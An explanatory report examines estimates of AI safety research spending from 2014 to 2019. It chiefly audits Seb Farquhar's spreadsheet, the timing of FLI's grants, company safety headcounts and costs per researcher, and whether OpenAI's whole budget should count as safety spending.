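# Estimates of Total AI Safety Spending, 2014 to 2019

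## What counted as AI safety spending, and who was spending?

AI safety is research into how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. In 2014 two small institutes did almost all of it. Two years later more than 50 organisations had programmes on the subject, and by early 2019 a single foundation had promised the field more than $100 million. The totals quoted for these years come from a few private attempts to add up the money, most of them by people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give money and time.

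Most estimates of AI safety spending for 2014 to 2019 count only work by people who say they aim to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI, or use a similar scope. This is narrower than the phrase "AI safety" suggests. Seb Farquhar, whose count appears in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), added up the budgets of organisations that work explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, the danger that AI far more capable than people could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He included projects that described themselves as AI safety, or that people in the field described to him that way. If an organisation also did other work, he counted an estimated share of its budget.

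Farquhar counted work by its purpose, which excluded a good deal of useful computer science. He left out researchers working on verification (proving that a program meets its specification), auditing (inspecting systems for faults) or transparency (trying to make a system's decisions intelligible) if their reasons were unconnected with existential risk. He also left out people working on near-term AI policy. He excluded mainstream computer science on practical grounds, because its relevance is hard to judge and its budgets are hard to get. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, similarly distinguish people concerned with extreme risks from the larger AI ethics movement, which concentrates on bias, accountability and transparency. They add that the two groups share many worries.

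### Who entered the field, and when

The older of the two institutes is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. It began in 2000 under another name to build a friendly superhuman AI, and later turned to the dangers of such a machine. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of Oxford University. *Timeline of AI safety* dates its founding to 2005. Its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied threats to humanity in general, and AI was one of the main ones.

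Farquhar puts the combined AI safety spending of the two organisations, MIRI and FHI, at $1.75 million in 2014, but the figures in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 survey of the field by the foundation Open Philanthropy, add up to more than $2.2 million. The survey lists $1,237,557 in contributions to MIRI for 2014 and a budget of about $1 million for FHI in 2013. Both sources could be right, because contributions are not the same as spending, the FHI figure is for a different year, and part of FHI's budget went to risks other than AI.

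Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI safety a much larger audience. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new volunteer-run charity in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and many leading AI researchers signed its open letter calling for work on making AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, then promised FLI $10 million for a worldwide research programme, as Siegel reported in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). That was more than five times Farquhar's figure for the whole field's spending in 2014. Most of the gift was for technical research and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University.

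Musk's gift reached researchers slowly. FLI set aside about $6 million for a first round of grants, which Musk's terms spread over three years at $2 million a year. Nearly 300 teams applied, asking for almost $100 million. Open Philanthropy thought that too many good proposals would miss out and added $1,186,000. In *And the winners are…* (2015), Tegmark announced that FLI had chosen 37 teams and planned to pay them about $7 million over three years, with most projects due to start by September 2015. The winners included MIRI and groups at universities that had never had money earmarked for AI safety. FHI and CSER shared a £1 million grant, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). FLI kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for later. In 2018 it awarded $2 million in a second round, for which 181 teams had requested $47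 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019).

Companies started safety work at about the same time, on a very small scale. Farquhar thought Google DeepMind had three to four full-time equivalents on technical safety at the end of 2016, most of whom had only just joined. (A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person's full working year, or part-time work that adds up to it.) He put OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, at 0.5 to 1.5. MIRI, by comparison, had seven research fellows. OpenAI was then a year-old non-profit with Musk among its founders. Its backers had pledged it $1 billion, but *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* (Gaensbauer, 2016) pointed out that the money was for AI research in general.

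Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the dominant funder from 2016. It gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In May 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, made AI risk a major priority in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (an essay, not the 2015 survey of the same title). He knew of no other private funder of similar size in the field except Musk, whose attention had moved to OpenAI. A few months later Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), under the computer scientist Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. The grant was its largest to the field so far and brought its total giving there to about $7.5 million, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

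Much bigger grants followed. *Timeline of AI safety* lists $30 million for OpenAI and $3.75 million for MIRI in 2017, then $55 million over five years for the new Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* puts the foundation's giving on AI risk at over $110 million by early 2019, nearly fifteen times the 2016 figure. The grants to OpenAI and CSET total $85 million, so the growth was very uneven.

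Other donors gave smaller but not negligible amounts. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had supported the field since its early days, gave through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative from 2017 and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund from 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists, opened in 2017. That year, several people who had become rich from cryptocurrency gave to MIRI.

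### Scope, side and date

Anyone totaling AI safety spending has to decide which work counts, whose accounts to add up, and which year to assign the money to.

The purpose test for scope is hard to apply consistently. FLI's 2015 call for proposals invited work on verification, security, the labour market and autonomous weapons. Farquhar appears to have counted all of the resulting grants, including those for verification projects much like others that were left out because ordinary science grants funded them. OpenAI poses a similar problem on a larger scale, because its whole budget, if counted as safety spending, would dwarf that of every other organisation in the field. Foundations also define the field differently. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* programme covers both technical research on accidents and strategic and policy work to prepare society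 for major advances in AI, so a total built from its grants may include policy research that Farquhar would have left out.

Researchers can estimate total spending from the budgets of recipients or the grants of funders. A recipient-side estimate is the total of the budgets of the organisations that do the work. It can include small donations and the salaries that companies pay their own safety researchers, but the estimator must know of every organisation and guess any budget that isn't public. A funder-side estimate is the total of the grants that donors and foundations make. Open Philanthropy publishes a database of its grants, so this kind of estimate is quick to make and easy for others to check, but it misses what companies spend on their own staff and tends to miss small gifts. Both methods can count the same dollar more than once when donated money is passed on as new grants, known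 as regranting, because that dollar appears in several organisations' accounts.

Estimates for a single year depend on whether they count awards or spending. An award is money that a funder promises on a given date, often to be spent over several years. Spending is money used during a year on salaries, computing and overheads. Suppose a foundation promises a university group $3 million in January 2016, to be spent evenly over three years. Counting awards puts all $3 million in 2016, while counting spending puts $1 million in each year from 2016 to 2018. The two methods give the same total for the whole period but can differ widely for a single year, and when a field is growing quickly, a year's awards exceed its spending.

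Musk's $10 million gift shows how the choice of date can affect an estimate. If the gift is dated by its announcement, all of it counts toward 2015. Farquhar tried to date money by when the work happened, and he assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing until 2016. He estimated $3.28 million for the entire field in 2015. Gaensbauer, who was thinking about funding received, estimated $5 million to $10 million for the same year. Most of the gap could come from how they dated the money rather than from disagreement about the size of the field.

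### Why people wanted a total

After Musk's gift, some donors held back because they thought good uses for further donations had become harder to find. Gaensbauer thought this worry was premature. He estimated that AI safety organisations could have used between $10 million and $25 million well in 2016, though he had also heard people name a trillion dollars as the proper level, and he doubted that asking how much money the field needed made sense before anyone had settled what the field was. He thought that talented programmers who wrongly believed money was the bottleneck might take well-paid jobs in order to donate when they could have done the research themselves, and that small organisations might go under if people wrongly believed the field had plenty.

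80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, published *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) to find gaps in how the movement divided its money and people among causes. It estimated that AI received about 13% of the two combined, but called the estimate extremely rough. People from effective altruist organisations who attended a 2020 meeting had put the ideal share at 28%.

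Spending totals are also used to argue that AI safety is neglected. Open Philanthropy chose its causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. A problem is neglected if other people are doing little about it. In 2016 Karnofsky called AI risk highly neglected based on a survey of researchers, funders and institutions, but did not estimate total spending. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a later guide from the same careers organisation, gives a spending figure for 2020 under the heading of neglectedness. A smaller figure strengthens the case for neglectedness, and a narrower scope produces a smaller figure. Farquhar's reasons for his narrow scope are sensible, and the choice is not evidence of bad faith, but his totals measure only what one community spent on its own programme, which is less than everything that anyone spent on making AI safe.

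The main estimates, with their headline figures, are these:

- Farquhar (2017): $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017.
- Gaensbauer (2016): $5 million to $10 million received in 2015.
- The yearly charity comparisons, which began in 2016: separate budgets with no total for the field, among them about $3.15 million for MIRI and FHI together in 2016.
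- 80,000 Hours (2021): $40 million in 2019.
- *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*: around $50 million in 2020, a year after the period ends.

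## How did Seb Farquhar total the years 2014 to 2017?

Farquhar published his count on 1 February 2017 on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement. AI Impacts, a small project that studies how AI may develop, reposted it later that month. He made his spreadsheet public, so anyone can recalculate the totals. Each line covers one project and gives the organisation, the field of work, a budget for each year from 2014 to 2017 and usually a source.

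The budgets Farquhar used for the projects he counted vary a lot in quality. For MIRI he used figures from its 2016 fundraiser, and for FHI he relied on a conversation. For most university groups he spread a 2015 grant from FLI over the following years by a fixed formula. For Google DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI he estimated how many people worked on safety and assumed a cost of $300,000 for each.

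For organisations that worked only partly on AI safety, Farquhar used each one's mix of projects to estimate the share to count. His sheet lists the resulting amounts but not the shares, so readers can't tell, for example, how much of FHI's work he regarded as AI safety.

This method gives low figures for university groups. Most of their lines contain only the FLI grant, so a professor's ordinary salary is missing, and FLI capped overheads at 15%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 grant program*. The $300,000 for a company researcher includes overheads and computing. The same amount of work could therefore add much more to the total at DeepMind than at Stanford. Farquhar raised a similar concern. He warned that several key researchers' moves from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI had raised spending significantly but might have had a smaller effect on output.

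He wrote that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes in 2016. The sheet has 45 lines but only 33 different names, because Stanford has four lines and several other organisations have two or three. He may have known of programmes for which he had no budget, but they add nothing to his totals.

### The published table

Farquhar's table lists spending by field, in millions of dollars. "Strategy" covers research on how governments, companies and others should handle advanced AI, and "rationality training" means courses in clearer reasoning.

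| Field of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | to be determined |
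| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

The lines of the sheet add up to the table's totals for 2014 and 2015. For 2016 they add up to $6.54 million, which is $0.02 million less than the table because of rounding. For 2017 they add up to $10.07 million, almost $1 million more than the table.

The table also swaps the ethics and outreach rows. In the sheet, the ethics lines add up to $0.17 million in 2016 and $1.10 million in 2017, and the outreach lines add up to $0.18 million and $0.16 million. The swap doesn't affect the totals, but it makes it look as if Farquhar expected outreach to grow more than sixfold in 2017. He expected outreach to stay about level and ethics to grow, because he had tentatively included two new university programmes under ethics.

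Some of his commentary doesn't fit his figures either. He wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but in his table they grew by 61%. Even FHI and its new strategy centre, taken alone, grew by 29%. He also thought that funding for non-technical work had not kept up with the field as a whole. That is true from 2014 to 2016, when technical spending grew almost fivefold and all other spending grew only 2.4 times, but between 2015 and 2016 both roughly doubled. He warned that he might have put some projects in the wrong field, and a few of his choices are odd. For example, he put a Harvard project on mechanism design for AI under strategy.

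### Where the growth came from

The 2014 total has only two lines, $0.95 million for MIRI and $0.80 million for FHI. The table below, again in millions of dollars, groups all 45 lines to show how the total grew after 2014.

| Lines in the sheet | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Rise, 2014 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 FLI grants, without the strategy centre | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Three company teams | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
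| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 0.80 |
| FHI and its strategy centre | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Four new university programmes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| FLI's own outreach and conferences | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.54 | 4.79 |

In 2015 MIRI and the companies each added $0.70 million, nearly all of that year's increase. The FLI grants contributed most to the 2016 increase. Over the two years, FLI's 33 grants and the three company teams account for about 70% of the growth. Farquhar had to estimate both groups' spending from assumptions rather than accounts.

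Part of the growth comes from what Farquhar chose to count. He listed no spending for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank, in 2014 or 2015, although he called it the main long-standing strategy centre working on AI apart from FHI. He counted only its FLI grant, so its spending starts when the grant does. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills and had long offered its courses to people in AI safety, spent $920,000 in 2015 by his account. He counted none of that, and only $0.04 million for 2016, which was also an FLI grant. A stricter comparison would have treated these organisations' other work the same way in every year, either leaving it out or including some of it. The 2014 figure would then have been a little higher and the growth a little slower.

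### When did FLI's grantees spend their money?

Farquhar assumed that every FLI grantee spent nothing in 2015, 37% of its grant in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists all 37 awards and their amounts, so readers can check how he applied this schedule. For each of the 33 grants, the 2016 figure in the sheet is 37% of the award, to the nearest $10,000.

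The sheet includes all but three of FLI's awards. Those three paid for a study of how to regulate autonomous artificial agents, a study of human control over autonomous weapons, and a one-day summit on AI and the future of work. All three look like near-term policy, which Farquhar excluded, so he probably left them out on purpose. But he kept a $200,000 project on the threat that AI poses to the financial system, which is about as close to near-term policy as the three he left out.

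Working backwards from the 2016 lines gives awards of about $4.84 million, close to the $4.88 million total for the 33 awards on FLI's list. FLI also awarded $1.5 million to Bostrom at FHI for the Strategic AI Research Centre, which has its own line in the sheet. Adding this grant and the three missing awards ($0.32 million) to the 33 listed awards gives a total of $6.70 million.

FLI itself put the total at $7.1 million, and its list doesn't account for the remaining $0.4 million. The list gives recommended amounts, so the final ones may have been higher. Or $7.1 million may have been the money available, since Open Philanthropy had topped up FLI's planned $6 million to roughly that amount. Either way, the discrepancy would change Farquhar's 2016 total by less than $0.2 million.

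The timing matters more, because Farquhar seems to have taken FLI's payments and moved them back by a year. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89% of it on research grants. In 2016 it spent $2.6 million, 84% of it on research projects, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017). Grantees therefore received about $2.58 million in 2015 and $2.18 million in 2016, or 37% and 31% of $7 million. These are exactly Farquhar's percentages, one year earlier. The 2016 accounts came out after his article, but FLI had funded his project and could have given him the figures.

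He described the delay as slight and said it was there because money usually takes several months to get through university bureaucracies, but he used a delay of a whole year. FLI wanted most projects to start by September 2015, and some work did happen that year. In September the computer scientist Francesca Rossi gave a conference talk with the same title as her FLI project. FLI also credits two papers from 2015 to the grant of Owain Evans, an Oxford researcher. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected her $49,310 grant to pay for one year of work from September 2015. Under Farquhar's schedule she would still have had about a third of it left at the end of 2017.

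Some evidence also supports Farquhar's schedule. FLI described most of its payments in 2016 as first instalments, as it had in 2015, and most of those in 2017 as second instalments of three-year projects. If those descriptions are accurate, many projects were running well behind the original timetable, though FLI may have copied the sentence from one year's report to the next. A paper from 2015 also doesn't prove that anyone had spent grant money by then. Farquhar admitted that his schedule would be wrong for individual grants.

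He didn't apply the schedule to the Strategic AI Research Centre. He lists $0.13 million for it in 2015 and $0.50 million in each of the next two years, which matches $1.5 million spread evenly over three years from October 2015. The table below shows how his totals, in millions of dollars, would change if the other 33 grants were spread the same way, and how they would change if those grants were counted when FLI paid them.

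| Timing of the 33 grants | 2015 total | 2016 total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's schedule | 3.28 | 6.56 | 100% |
| Even spending over three years from October 2015 | 3.69 | 6.38 | 73% |
| Year in which FLI paid the money | 5.09 | 6.27 | 23% |

The last row shows money received, which grantees can't have spent all at once, so it is best read as an upper limit on spending in 2015. It falls within Gaensbauer's range of $5 million to $10 million for that year, which supports the idea that he and Farquhar differed mainly about dates. The 2016 total is about the same under either schedule. The doubling between 2015 and 2016 is much less certain, because it depends on grantees having spent none of these grants before January 2016.

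Farquhar appears to have applied the schedule to FLI's own expenses as well, which must be a mistake. In 2015 FLI spent 3% of its $2.9 million on outreach and 5% on conferences, or about $87,000 and $145,000. Multiplying these amounts by 37% and 31% gives all four of the sheet's figures for FLI's outreach and conferences in 2016 and 2017. But FLI had already spent this money in 2015, with most of the conference share going to the Puerto Rico meeting that January. About $0.23 million therefore belongs in 2015, where the sheet has nothing. FLI's actual outreach and conference spending in 2016 was about $0.34 million, compared with $0.08 million in the sheet, though some of the outreach may have been about subjects other than AI.

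### How the figures compare with accounts

MIRI is the easiest organisation to check, because American charities have to publish their tax returns. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists MIRI's total expenses for every year that Farquhar's sheet covers.

| Year | MIRI in the sheet | Expenses in MIRI's tax return |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.95 million | $947,787 |
| 2015 | $1.65 million | $1,652,563 |
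| 2016 | $1.75 million | $1,764,736 |
| 2017 (forecast) | $2.00 million | $2,123,167 |

The sheet's figures for MIRI's spending in 2014 to 2016 are right to within 1%, and its forecast for 2017 was about 6% too low. Two of MIRI's FLI grants are also listed separately in the sheet, so they may be counted twice. Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey used MIRI's 2014 contributions, which exceeded its spending by about $0.29 million. The gap was much larger in 2017, when MIRI received $5.85 million in contributions and spent $2.12 million, so an estimate based on donations would have been almost three times its actual spending.

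FHI's spending is harder to check because it was part of a university. Open Philanthropy (2017) put its annual expenses at around £1 million in March 2017, or about $1.23 million at the exchange rate used for that grant. Farquhar had $1.20 million for FHI and the strategy centre together in 2016, so he must have counted almost all of FHI as AI safety, even though it also worked on biotechnology risks and on what he called macrostrategy, the study of humanity's long-term prospects. He seems to have been stricter for 2014, because his $0.80 million is about four fifths of the $1 million budget that Open Philanthropy had reported for 2013. If four fifths were also right for 2016, his total for that year would fall by about $0.2 million.

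The growth of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Farquhar's sheet is plausible. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* describes the institute as having grown by one third that year, against 29% in the sheet, but doesn't specify whether that means staff or money. The yearly charity comparisons have slightly more for MIRI and FHI together in 2016, about $3.15 million against Farquhar's $2.95 million.

The sheet has no line for CSER, which clearly belongs there, although it has one for the newer Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge. The total may still include a little of CSER's money, because the strategy centre was a joint Oxford-Cambridge proposal, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. CSER studied several kinds of catastrophe, so only part of its budget would count. Farquhar acknowledged that he might have missed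 organisations and asked readers to send corrections.

### The forecast for 2017

The 2017 total is $9.09 million in the table and $10.5 million in the heading above the chart, but the lines of the sheet add up to $10.07 million.

Most of the difference comes from CFAR. Farquhar had no budget for it, so he left its row in the table open, but for the charts he assumed it would spend $1 million, the figure also used in the sheet. Without CFAR, the table's rows add up to $9.06 million, and the extra $0.03 million in its total is probably the 2017 share of CFAR's FLI grant. Adding $1 million for CFAR gives roughly $10.1 million, which leaves $0.4 million of the total in the chart heading unexplained. Farquhar revised the article on 7 February, so the heading may come from an earlier version of the sheet, but this is a guess.

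The $10.5 million figure is the most likely to mislead, because it implies growth of 60% in a year. Growth in the sheet is 54%, or about 40% if CFAR is left out of both years. Leaving CFAR out is fairer because it was already spending nearly $1 million a year in 2015, so its appearance in 2017 reflects a change in what Farquhar counted.

Three university programmes make up the largest part of the forecast increase, at $1.4 million. Farquhar forecast $0.5 million each for CHAI, the Leverhulme centre and a new ethics programme at Carnegie Mellon University. The three identical round numbers look like placeholders, and his note on the Carnegie Mellon programme reads "Few details". He called the 2017 data "a very loose guess" and hadn't asked the centres how quickly they could hire. CHAI had $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, so it could afford to spend $0.5 million. It is difficult to establish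 whether it did, because CHAI is part of a public university and files no separate tax return.

He also expected FHI and its strategy centre to grow from $1.2 million to $1.8 million, which looks high. Open Philanthropy awarded FHI about $2 million in March 2017, but FHI planned to put £1 million of it into reserves, leaving roughly $760,000 for new staff. FHI would have had to spend most of that remainder by December to reach the forecast from this grant alone. It had other funders, so the figure isn't impossible.

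The forecast for the FLI grantees, including the strategy centre, was about $2 million. FLI paid out only around $1.2 million in research grants during 2017, or 61% of the $2 million it spent that year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018). The forecast could still be right, because on Farquhar's schedule, by the end of 2016 the grantees had spent only about half of the $4.8 million they had received. He expected most of the remaining money to run out in 2018 and warned of a possible "funding cliff" that year.

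Farquhar's forecast left out a research centre planned by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and FLI's second round of grants, though he knew both were coming. He hoped the second round would arrive in time to keep the first grantees going. FLI didn't open the competition for that round until December 2017, so leaving it out didn't affect the 2017 figure.

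## How much did companies spend on safety in their own labs?

Company spending is the least certain part of any total for these years. Farquhar could take MIRI's budget from its published figures, but no AI company published a budget for safety research, so he had to guess how many people at each lab worked on safety and multiply by a guess at what each one cost. People outside the labs still rely on headcounts. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), Olson judged the companies' commitment to safety from a rough estimate of their staffing.

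### Farquhar's headcounts

Farquhar estimated that companies spent $1.60 million on AI safety in 2016, about a quarter of his $6.56 million estimate for the whole field. He assumed a cost of $300,000 per researcher, so dividing each lab's figure by that amount gives the headcount he used for that lab.

| Lab | Spending in 2016 | Implied FTE | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | $1.00 million | 3.3 | One researcher and three new hires |
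| OpenAI | $0.45 million | 1.5 | Perhaps one person full-time and another half-time |
| Google Brain | $0.15 million | 0.5 | Informal conversations |
| Total | $1.60 million | 5.3 | |

Farquhar wrote on the CEA blog that he had talked to some of the company researchers and to people outside the companies, and he called the results very rough. So few people were involved that adding or removing one researcher changes the figure for company spending by almost a fifth.

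Farquhar's $1.00 million for DeepMind would pay for 3.3 people for a whole year, but most of the team had only just joined at the end of 2016. He seems to have counted the December team for all twelve months, which goes against his own rule of counting money when the work happened. If the first researcher worked all year and the three recruits worked three months each, DeepMind would have used 1.75 FTE and spent about $0.53 million. The field's total would then fall to about $6.1 million, or $5.9 million if the recruits worked only one month each.

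The OpenAI figure for 2015 has a similar problem. Farquhar's spreadsheet lists $0.15 million, enough to fund half a researcher for the whole year, but OpenAI only launched that December. Removing this money and counting three months of spending on DeepMind's recruits lowers both years' totals, so spending across the field still grows by 94% between 2015 and 2016, compared with 100% in the published table.

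### What did one researcher cost?

The $300,000 was probably too low to cover salary, overheads and computing. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, reported that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. As a non-profit, OpenAI couldn't offer stock, but its salaries were also high. One of the two people behind Farquhar's OpenAI figure appears to be Dario Amodei. OpenAI paid him $384,167 in 2018, according to *Openai Inc*, ProPublica's summary of its tax returns.

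Average costs per employee across whole labs give a wider range. OpenAI spent $11.2 million in 2016 and employed 52 people, an average of $216,000, but some of them joined partway through the year, so a full year of work cost more. By 2018 its average was $456,000. DeepMind's was about $620,000 in 2017, based on the $433 million of expenses and roughly 700 staff in Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions*. The staff number comes from a remark by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, because the accounts didn't include one.

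These averages could overstate the cost of a safety researcher, because they include the computing for a lab's biggest projects. OpenAI's pay and benefits came to $15.4 million in 2018, less than a third of its expenses, according to Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. Another $31 million or so was spent on things other than the listed categories, which include rent, legal fees and travel, and most of it was probably computing. OpenAI was then training a team of programs to play the video game Dota 2 against professionals. Some of its safety team's experiments were much smaller. Daniel Ziegler, an engineer on that team, described one in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), in which the team taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip by asking people, a few hundred times, which of two attempts was better.

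The table below shows how the field's total spending for 2016, in millions of dollars, depends on the cost per researcher. The last column counts three months' work for each of DeepMind's three recruits.

| Cost per researcher | Company spending | Field total | Field total with late hires adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 1.60 | 6.56 | 6.09 |
| $600,000 | 3.20 | 8.16 | 7.21 |
| $1,000,000 | 5.33 | 10.29 | 8.71 |

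Doubling the cost per person to $600,000 raises the 2016 total by 24%, and companies' share of it from 24% to 39%. The $1 million case is deliberately high, since it doubles the top of Metz's salary range to cover overheads and computing. Changing the cost affects growth much less than the total, because Farquhar used the same cost in every year. At $600,000 per person, the 2015 total also rises, from $3.28 million to $3.98 million, and growth in 2016 is 105%.

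Stephen McAleese later used a more detailed version of the same method. For each of four companies, he multiplied the size of the safety team by the median salary, then roughly doubled the result. He based the doubling on employment costs, which add about 30% to a salary, and on the tax returns of two non-profits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, a newer safety laboratory. He estimated spending of $32 million for 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

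That range is probably too narrow. McAleese's separate ranges for the four companies add up to $12 million at the low end and $73 million at the high end. The combined range is tighter presumably because his model treats the errors as independent, so a guess that is too high for one company tends to offset one that is too low for another. But he guessed all four team sizes in much the same way, and could easily have been too high or too low on all of them. He was also estimating what the same teams would cost to run as non-profits, which he thought made his figure conservative, since a company like OpenAI probably spends much more on computing.

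McAleese's result can't be projected back to 2019, because two of the four companies in his model, Anthropic and Conjecture, didn't exist then, and Anthropic had the largest safety team. Most of the difference from Farquhar's $1.60 million comes from headcount. McAleese assumed between 25 and 95 staff across the four companies, compared with five in Farquhar's estimate. McAleese's cost per person was $400,000 at DeepMind and $600,000 at OpenAI. Applying those rates to Farquhar's headcounts, with Google Brain at DeepMind's rate, gives only $2.4 million.

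### What did the labs spend on everything?

A lab can't have spent more on safety than it spent in total, so published accounts set an upper bound. OpenAI filed American tax returns and DeepMind filed accounts at Companies House, the British company registry. Google Brain was part of Google and had no accounts of its own.

| Year | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.2 million | £164 million ($213 million) |
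| 2017 | $28.7 million | £333.8 million ($433 million) |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | £398 million for staff alone |
| 2019 | $3.3 million (non-profit only) | £717 million |

The 2018 DeepMind figure, from The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*, covers only staff and related costs. The 2019 figure, from City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses*, covers administrative expenses, including £468 million in staff and related costs.

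OpenAI's non-profit reported spending $3.3 million in 2019, 94% less than the year before. The fall reflects OpenAI's move of most of its work into a new for-profit company that year, because the non-profit's tax return leaves out what that company spent. Most of the pay of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, also came from outside the non-profit in 2019. He received $29,167 from the non-profit and $234,274 from related organisations.

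The upper bounds are too loose to help much with the size of the safety teams. Farquhar's estimates for 2016 are $1.00 million for DeepMind, less than 0.5% of its expenses, and $0.45 million for OpenAI, or 4%. Either could be ten times too low and still fall below the limit. The accounts are more useful as a check on cost per head. DeepMind's staff and related costs were £104.7 million in 2016, nearly two thirds of its expenses, and it spent another £41.1 million on things such as property and computer systems, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*. Where staff were the main expense, the safety team's share of the staff should be a fair guide to its share of the cost. This wouldn't work as well for OpenAI in 2018, when computing probably cost more than people.

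### Should all of OpenAI count?

OpenAI's entire budget could arguably count as safety spending. Ziegler described its mission as building safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and its 2018 tax return listed helping the world build safe AI among its aims. A donor who believed a careful lab needed to be at the front of the field could regard all of OpenAI's research as safety work.

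Replacing Farquhar's $0.45 million with OpenAI's full expenses raises the field's 2016 total from $6.56 million to $17.35 million. For 2017, the lines of his spreadsheet add up to $10.07 million, and the same change raises that to $38.3 million. In 2018, OpenAI alone spent more than the $40 million that 80,000 Hours estimates the effective altruism movement spent on AI safety in 2019. A series that counted all of OpenAI's spending would mostly show OpenAI's growth. If it relied on the tax returns, it would also falsely show a sharp drop in 2019.

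Ziegler's account of OpenAI is a good reason not to count the lab's whole budget as safety spending. When he had been there for about four months, he told Wiblin and Harris that most of OpenAI was focused on research and large engineering projects to advance AI, while the safety team tried to use those advances to build systems that do what people want. The main technical achievements in OpenAI's 2018 tax return were a robot hand that could manipulate objects and the Dota 2 programs. Farquhar counted only the relevant share of an organisation that worked partly on safety, and by that rule OpenAI's share was small. A total built from grants may overstate safety spending in the same way, by counting Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in full.

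### Is there any evidence for 2018 and 2019?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of company safety spending for 2018 or 2019. The few clues about team size come mostly from people giving career advice.

The best evidence concerns OpenAI. In late 2018, an engineer who was advising others on safety jobs believed that its safety team had four to seven researchers and two to five research engineers, or six to twelve people in total. Farquhar's figure two years earlier was 1.5 FTE. At $300,000 to $600,000 per person, the team would have cost between $1.8 million and $7.2 million in 2018, or 3% to 14% of OpenAI's expenses. This is only an illustration. The engineer wasn't on the team, and around the same time someone working at CHAI doubted that they could name everyone on it.

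There is even less information about DeepMind's spending. By late 2018 it had at least two groups doing safety work, one on advanced AI and one on making present-day systems robust. A year later, the researcher Jan Leike led one of three teams in its technical group on artificial general intelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). The number of teams doesn't help much in estimating spending without the number of people in each. A count from September 2018 found 37 researchers with a safety focus outside MIRI and another 38 who worked on safety part-time, but it gave only the totals, so it isn't clear how many worked for companies.

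Some of the relevant work also happened outside the safety teams. Catherine Olsson, who had moved from OpenAI to Google Brain, told Wiblin and Harris that she worked on machine learning systems that are hard to fool, which she thought might contribute to the safety of powerful AI. Farquhar's test depends on people's reasons for doing the work, which an outsider would have had to learn by interviewing them. He could therefore have counted Olsson and left out a colleague who was doing the same research for other reasons.

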